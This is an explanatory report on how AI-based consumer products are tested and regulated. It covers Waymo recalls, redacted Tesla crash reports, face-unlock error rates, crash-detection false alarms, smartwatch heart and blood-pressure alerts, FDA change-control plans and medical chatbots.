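On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy for it by 30 November, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand, and Waymo finished the software update for it on 6 November. This recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's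 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). If the car moved off because it no longer detected the officer, the fault resembles the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's history when her classification changed. Developers could easily stage a test in which a van passes in front of the officer, but they would first have to think of the case.

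Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Both faults occurred despite its low overall crash rate, and a company that monitored only crashes would have missed them.

### Crash reports without the explanation

For most other companies, outsiders have to rely largely on crash reports. An NHTSA order requires manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact, according to *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026). The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before it, but it also includes crashes that the driver caused after taking over. The order doesn't cover dangerous errors that end without a crash, and outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the reports without published mileage.

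The public versions can also lack the most useful information, as they do for two fatal crashes in October 2025 that were not publicly known to involve Tesla driver assistance until August 2026. In the first, a lorry clipped a Tesla Model 3 standing in the centre lane of a Florida freeway at night and pushed it into another lorry. In the second, also at night, a pickup truck hit the back of a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. In *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026) and *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (2026), the journalist Fred Lambert matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA, which list driver assistance as engaged in both cars.

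Neither public report explains why the car had stopped, and the Florida police couldn't explain it either. Tesla redacted the narrative of the crash, the software version and the entry on whether the system was within its operating area, calling them confidential business information (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, in which case the fix would be better perception. Or the driver may have stopped responding and the system halted the car in its lane as a precaution, in which case the fix would be a fallback that takes the car to the shoulder. The system may also not have caused the stop, even though it was engaged.

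Tesla may have a case for withholding a narrative that describes how its system works. Its case for withholding the software version is much weaker, because any owner can read it on the car's screen. NHTSA receives the unredacted reports and can investigate, but outsiders can't check whether the two crashes had the same cause or whether a later update removed that cause.

Redacted reports do not allow a reliable count of fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot or FSD, because matching a report to a crash requires a police or press account with enough detail. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the journalists' continuing investigation had identified three more cases. The number of known cases is growing partly because the journalists are identifying more of them, so it is a poor guide to whether the system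 has become more dangerous.

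## Assuring face unlock, crash detection and health alerts on phones

Far more people use phones and the watches paired with them than use self-driving cars, and manufacturers usually release new models every year. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* estimates that half a billion smartwatches, about one for every sixteen people, contain the optical pulse sensor that heart alerts rely on. With that many watches in use, an error could happen to someone every hour and still be so rare on any one watch that a tester could wear it for decades without seeing the error.

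Safety rules cover only some of these products' functions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that checks for signs of disease as a medical device and reviews it. Face unlock and crash detection go on sale without a comparable review. The table covers Apple's versions of four functions.

| Function | Does it use a neural network? | US review before sale |
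| --- | --- | --- |
| Face unlock | Yes, one to match faces and another to detect fakes | None comparable |
| Crash detection | Apple describes trained algorithms but not their type | None comparable |
| Irregular-rhythm alerts | Yes, since the version that the FDA cleared in 2021 | FDA clearance |
| High-blood-pressure alerts | Yes, followed by simpler linear models | FDA clearance |

### Face unlock and the one-in-a-million figure

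A phone with face unlock computes how closely a new scan resembles the owner's enrolled face, and unlocks if the resemblance exceeds a threshold. Engineers measure three kinds of error:

- The false match rate, which Android's documents call the false acceptance rate, is how often the phone accepts a randomly chosen person who isn't the owner.
- The false rejection rate is how often it rejects the owner.
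- The spoof acceptance rate is how often it accepts a fake, such as a photograph or mask of the owner.

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false rejections. Google (2018) pointed out that neither rate accounts for an active attacker, so a phone with low rates of both errors may still unlock for a printed photograph.

According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the probability that a random person could unlock somebody's phone with Face ID is less than one in a million. It can be as high as one in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. If a random person tried to unlock each of a billion phones once a year, a probability of one in a million would mean about 1,000 phones unlocked each year.

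A company can use a few thousand volunteers to test, before release, a claim that face unlock wrongly matches fewer than one in a million pairs of people. It can't do the same for a car's death rate, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million comparisons between different people without a match. Scanning 2,450 people and comparing each with everyone else gives 2,450 × 2,449 ÷ 2, or about 3 million pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each face appears in 2,449 of them, so a careful study would use more people.

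The figure is for a random person, but the people most likely to pick up someone's phone are relatives. Apple warns that false matches are more likely for twins and siblings who look like the owner, and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. The option to unlock while wearing a mask raises the probability further for both groups. Apple gives no numbers for these groups and advises anyone who is worried to use a passcode. The figure also excludes attempts to unlock the phone with a fake face and failures to recognize the owner.

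Other safeguards limit the damage from an error. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts and before anyone can erase the phone or change the passcode. A stranger who gets in through a false match can read messages but can't lock the owner out by changing the passcode.

Face ID continues to adapt after sale. Apple says the phone can store new mathematical representations of the owner's face to keep up with changes such as a beard or different make-up. It may do this after a successful match, or after a near miss if the user immediately enters the passcode. A brother who resembles the owner and knows the passcode could presumably trigger this update too. The phone deletes the added data after a limited number of matches, or if the user stops matching it, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Testing newly enrolled phones would not detect the problem.

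### Android's graded tests

Many companies make Android phones, so Google sets common limits. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts face and fingerprint systems into three classes. Systems in every class must accept a random stranger no more than once in 50,000 attempts and reject the owner no more than 10% of the time. The classes differ in how well the systems resist fakes, what the phone allows them to unlock or authorize, and how well they protect their data.

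| Class | Spoof acceptance rate | Longest time before the phone asks for a PIN or password | Use by other apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (strong) | Up to 7% | 72 hours | Yes, including access to protected keys |
| 2 (weak) | 7% to 20% | 24 hours | Yes, but not to protected keys |
| 1 (convenience) | 20% to 30% | 24 hours | No |

Testers begin by looking for the system's weakest point. They print a good photograph of the enrolled person, cut around the face, bend it at the cheeks to imitate depth and cut holes for the tester's own eyes. They also vary the lighting and move the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees. Once they have found the position that works best, they attack from there and count:

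spoof acceptance rate = successful unlocks ÷ (people × attempts per person)

The minimum test is ten people with ten attempts each. If 7 of those 100 attempts succeed, the phone just meets the limit for the top class, but its true rate could be between about 3% and 14%. Android recommends 385 attempts per person, which for ten people means 3,850 attempts and about 32 hours of testing. Those attempts give much more information about the ten faces tested than about anyone else's. If the fake always worked for one person and never for the other nine, the rate would be 10%, and replacing that one person could change it to zero.

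Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports criticism that 7% is too lenient for the top class and that the limit should be closer to 1%. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts would get in about 30% of the time, compared with about 5% at the lower limit. The attacker still needs the phone and a good picture of its owner, but a thief who knows the victim may easily have both. The critics are right that a 7% limit is too lenient to be called "strong".

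The test also covers only copies of the owner's face. Android's instructions say that an attacker might some day use lights or a specially designed pattern that resembles nobody, and that the test will be revised if research shows that this works. Such a pattern would be an adversarial input, like the altered traffic signs that researchers use against driving networks.

### Crash detection and the ski slopes

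Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022. Its launch announcement listed an accelerometer that can measure up to 256 times the force of gravity, a gyroscope for rotation, a barometer for pressure changes in the car's cabin, GPS for changes in speed and a microphone for loud noises. Apple trained the algorithms that combine these signals on more than a million hours of driving and crash data. Apple didn't say whether the algorithms include a neural network, but distribution shift is a risk for any trained detector.

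When the phone or watch detects a severe crash, it alerts the user and calls emergency services if the user doesn't respond within 20 seconds, according to MacRumors (2023). A shorter wait would bring help slightly sooner to an unconscious driver but leave everyone else less time to cancel the call.

Even a very low error rate produces many calls. Suppose that 100 million phones each make one false call per decade:

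100,000,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000,000 false calls a year

10,000,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 27,000 false calls a day

Suppose also that one owner in 1,000 has a severe crash each year and that the phones detect every one. (These figures are invented.) The phones would make 10.1 million calls a year, of which 100,000 would be genuine. About 99% of the calls would be false, so dispatchers would soon learn to distrust them.

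The false calls that dispatchers received were also concentrated in a few places. Skiers move fast, stop suddenly when they fall, and may not notice an alert from a phone under thick clothing. MacRumors (2022) reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated crash notifications from the county's four ski areas in one weekend in December 2022. Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from skiers, none of them for a real emergency on the slopes, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*.

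It is less clear how much harm the false calls did. Summit County's director said the feature was diverting essential resources from people who needed them. The sheriff of nearby Grand County found the calls "problematic and time-consuming" but told reporters that they hadn't affected dispatch operations because dispatchers could often screen them out (KUNC, 2023). Smaller centres have fewer staff to handle such calls. In a Minnesota county of about 5,200 residents, where one dispatcher works at a time, officials estimated that false calls had taken up nearly 30 hours of staff time, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

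Apple's first fix, a November 2022 update with unspecified "optimizations" to Crash Detection, did not stop the calls from ski areas. Pitkin County's dispatch director said Apple had promised a further fix for the first quarter of 2023. Android Authority's *Apple's Crash Detection is flooding 911 dispatchers with false alarms* (2023) reports that by February some resorts were putting up signs asking visitors to update their devices or switch the feature off. Apple told Entrepreneur that recent updates had reduced the rate of mistaken detections, but only on devices whose owners had installed them.

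Apple launched crash detection in September, so the first ski season came after the phones were already on sale. Apple could have found the false calls earlier by asking volunteers to ski with the new phones, but only if someone had thought to test skiing. After the launch, emergency centres monitored the feature, but only for false calls. If Apple reduced these by requiring stronger signs of a crash, the phones may now miss some real crashes. To judge the fix, outsiders would need both the number of false calls per phone and the share of severe crashes that the phones still detect.

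### Irregular-rhythm alerts and the effect of rarity

A watch's optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how the volume of blood there changes with each heartbeat. Software can check these measurements for signs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The condition often causes no symptoms and can come and go, so an occasional check at a doctor's surgery may miss it.

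Apple tested the first version of its irregular-pulse alert in the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled 419,297 people without known atrial fibrillation, who used their own phones and watches. The software gave an alert only if at least five of six consecutive one-minute readings were irregular within 48 hours, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 people, or 0.52%, received an alert. Researchers mailed them an adhesive patch that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard measurement of the heart's electrical activity, for up to a week.

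Only 450 people returned a patch with usable data, and it showed atrial fibrillation in 153 of them (34%). All 450 had received their first alert before the patch arrived, so an irregular rhythm could have been real but stopped before the patch could record it. The study's better-known figure is 84%. *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* (2021) explains that this is the share of alerts during ECG recording that coincided with atrial fibrillation on the ECG. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* cites 84% as the share of all notifications that are accurate, which is a broader claim than the study can support.

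The study also couldn't show how many cases the watch missed, because people who received no alert didn't get a patch. In a similar study by Fitbit, about 1% of the 455,699 participants received an alert, which required at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm.

Two rates describe such a test better than its overall accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. The chance that an alert is right also depends on prevalence, the share of wearers who have the condition. Take 10,000 wearers, a prevalence of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

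| | Have the condition | Don't have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100 | 9,900 |
| Alerts | 90 | 99 |

Only 90 of the 189 alerts, or about 48%, are correct, even though the software wrongly flags just 1% of healthy people. If 10% of people had the condition, about 91% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

In 2021 Apple replaced the part of its algorithm that classifies heart rhythms with a convolutional neural network. The evidence from more than 400,000 people therefore concerns the old algorithm. Innolitics' *IRNF App*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, describes how Apple assured the new one. Apple trained the network on data from over 2,500 people and kept one set of recordings aside until development had finished. It also ran a clinical study of 573 people, who wore a watch and an ECG patch together for up to 13 days. Of 140 people in the analysis who had atrial fibrillation,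 124 received a correct alert, a sensitivity of 88.6%. Of 292 who didn't have it, 290 received no alert, a specificity of 99.3%.

Almost a third of these people had the condition, so nearly every alert in the study was correct. If only 1% had it, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 57% of alerts correct. That figure is uncertain. Two false alarms among 292 people are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 0.1% and 2.4%, so the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from about 90% to 27%. Some participants had already been diagnosed, but Apple intends the feature for people who have not been, and their episodes may be shorter and harder to detect.

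Follow-up takes work even when an alert is right. If half a billion watches sent alerts at the rate in the Apple Heart Study, 2.6 million people would need further tests. A week of ECG recording for each would produce about 18 million days of data.

### Blood-pressure alerts that miss most cases

Apple's high-blood-pressure alerts, which the FDA cleared in September 2025, target a much more common condition and miss many more cases. The watch records a minute of pulse data about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A deep network turns each recording into a set of features. Apple trained the network without blood-pressure labels on recordings from over 86,000 people, so it learned general patterns in the pulse signal. Linear models trained with blood-pressure readings from about 9,800 people then score the features for signs of high blood pressure. The phone averages the scores over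 30 days and sends an alert if the average exceeds a threshold.

Apple (2025) tested the feature on people without a previous diagnosis. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure twice a day with an ordinary arm cuff. Of the 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 supplied enough data:

| Average blood pressure | People | Received an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
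| Elevated, but below the limit for a diagnosis | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| High, stage 1 | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| High, stage 2 | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

The feature detected 41.2% of the people with high blood pressure and gave no alert to 92.3% of those without it. A pedestrian detector with that sensitivity would be useless, but a missed case here leaves the wearer no worse off than without the watch, unless the lack of an alert reassures them. Apple chose the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and tells users when they switch the feature on that it won't notify everyone with the condition.

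That reassurance may still be a risk. In a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen and colleagues applied Apple's rates to the US population. They estimated, according to MedTech Dive, that about 69% of people who get an alert have high blood pressure, and that 79% of those who get none don't have it. These figures imply that about 29% of the whole group has high blood pressure, so an alert raises a wearer's probability of having it from 29% to 69%, while the absence of an alert lowers it only to 21%. The University of Utah, where some of the researchers work, warns that people without an alert may skip a proper measurement with a cuff.

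Wearing the watch for longer gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. If errors in each 30-day period were independent, a specificity of 92.3% would leave only 62% of healthy wearers without an alert after six periods. In Apple's two-year study the figure was 86.4%, after adjustment for differences between the study groups. Evidently, the same people tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly. This leaves most healthy wearers without a false alert, whereas in a car, errors that persist from one image to the next are dangerous.

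### FDA clearance and changes agreed in advance

The first irregular-rhythm alert had no close equivalent on the market, so the FDA created a new category of device for it (FDA, 2018). Products in this category must meet special controls, including clinical testing, a hazard analysis, tests of whether people understand the alerts, and labels that describe the software's limits. Later products can use a shorter route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale.

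The comparison can be loose. FDA (2025) accepted the blood-pressure alerts as equivalent to a program that hospital clinicians use to look for a thickened heart muscle in ECG recordings. The two products detect different diseases from different signals for different users. But both suggest further tests instead of making a diagnosis, and the FDA concluded that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. This equivalence is weak evidence that a consumer's watch works. The clinical study is much better evidence, and the FDA publishes the study's size, results and margins of error. RDW, the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's system, has published nothing similar.

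Clearance took nearly seven months from the date the FDA received the application, a long time for a product with annual releases. A maker that had to apply again after every retraining might put off useful improvements, so US law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The plan lists the permitted changes and the tests each must pass. The maker can release a change that stays within the plan without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-based devices in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

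Apple has plans for both kinds of alert, which Innolitics and Innolitics reproduce in their copies of the FDA's documents:

| | Irregular rhythm (2023) | High blood pressure (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted changes to the model | A new threshold; retraining on more data with the same design and number of parameters | Retraining; new types of input, such as demographic data; different processing of the pulse signal; less precise stored numbers |
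| Permitted changes to the alert rule | The number of irregular readings and the time they must fall within | The rule itself, and the minimum amount of data |
| Required result | Performance equivalent to the version cleared in 2021 | Performance no worse than the first release |

Under both plans, the software can't keep learning on customers' watches. Apple must lock each new version before release, test it and tell users what has changed. In the blood pressure tests, participants wear the watch for 30 days. If an update comes with new hardware, they wear an old and a new watch at the same time and switch them between wrists on day 15, so that a difference between wrists isn't mistaken for a difference between versions.

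Comparing each version with the first release also prevents a slow decline. If each update could be up to one percentage point worse than the previous one, ten updates could add up to a ten-point drop without any of them failing a test.

These plans handle retraining better than the UN's rules on car software because they specify in advance what evidence a new version needs. They are easier to write for a watch than for a car, because high blood pressure is common enough for Apple to measure a new version's sensitivity directly on a couple of thousand people. The plans' main weakness is that the maker runs the tests and judges the results, although it must by law submit a new application for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety.

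### Assistants that answer medical questions

A phone's assistant can now use a language model, a network trained on text, to answer questions such as whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Under US law, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A general-purpose assistant that its maker doesn't offer for those purposes usually isn't a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA therefore doesn't require the maker to show how often the assistant recognises a description of a heart attack, though it does require Apple to show how often its watch recognises atrial fibrillation.

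A watch alert has only two possible outcomes, so engineers can count its errors. An assistant's answer can name the right illness and still give dangerous advice, or change when the user rewords the question. The user also has to describe the symptoms and act on the answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025), 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

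Those models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are out of date. The underlying problem may be harder to fix, because people often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. A newer model could help by asking better questions, but its score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether it does. That requires testing the assistant with its users, just as a Level 2 car has to be tested with its driver.

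The FDA can regulate a product that uses a language model if the maker offers it for a medical purpose. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* lists authorised AI devices, and the agency plans to identify those with language models in a future update. To help with this, it encourages makers to describe the technology in their public summaries.
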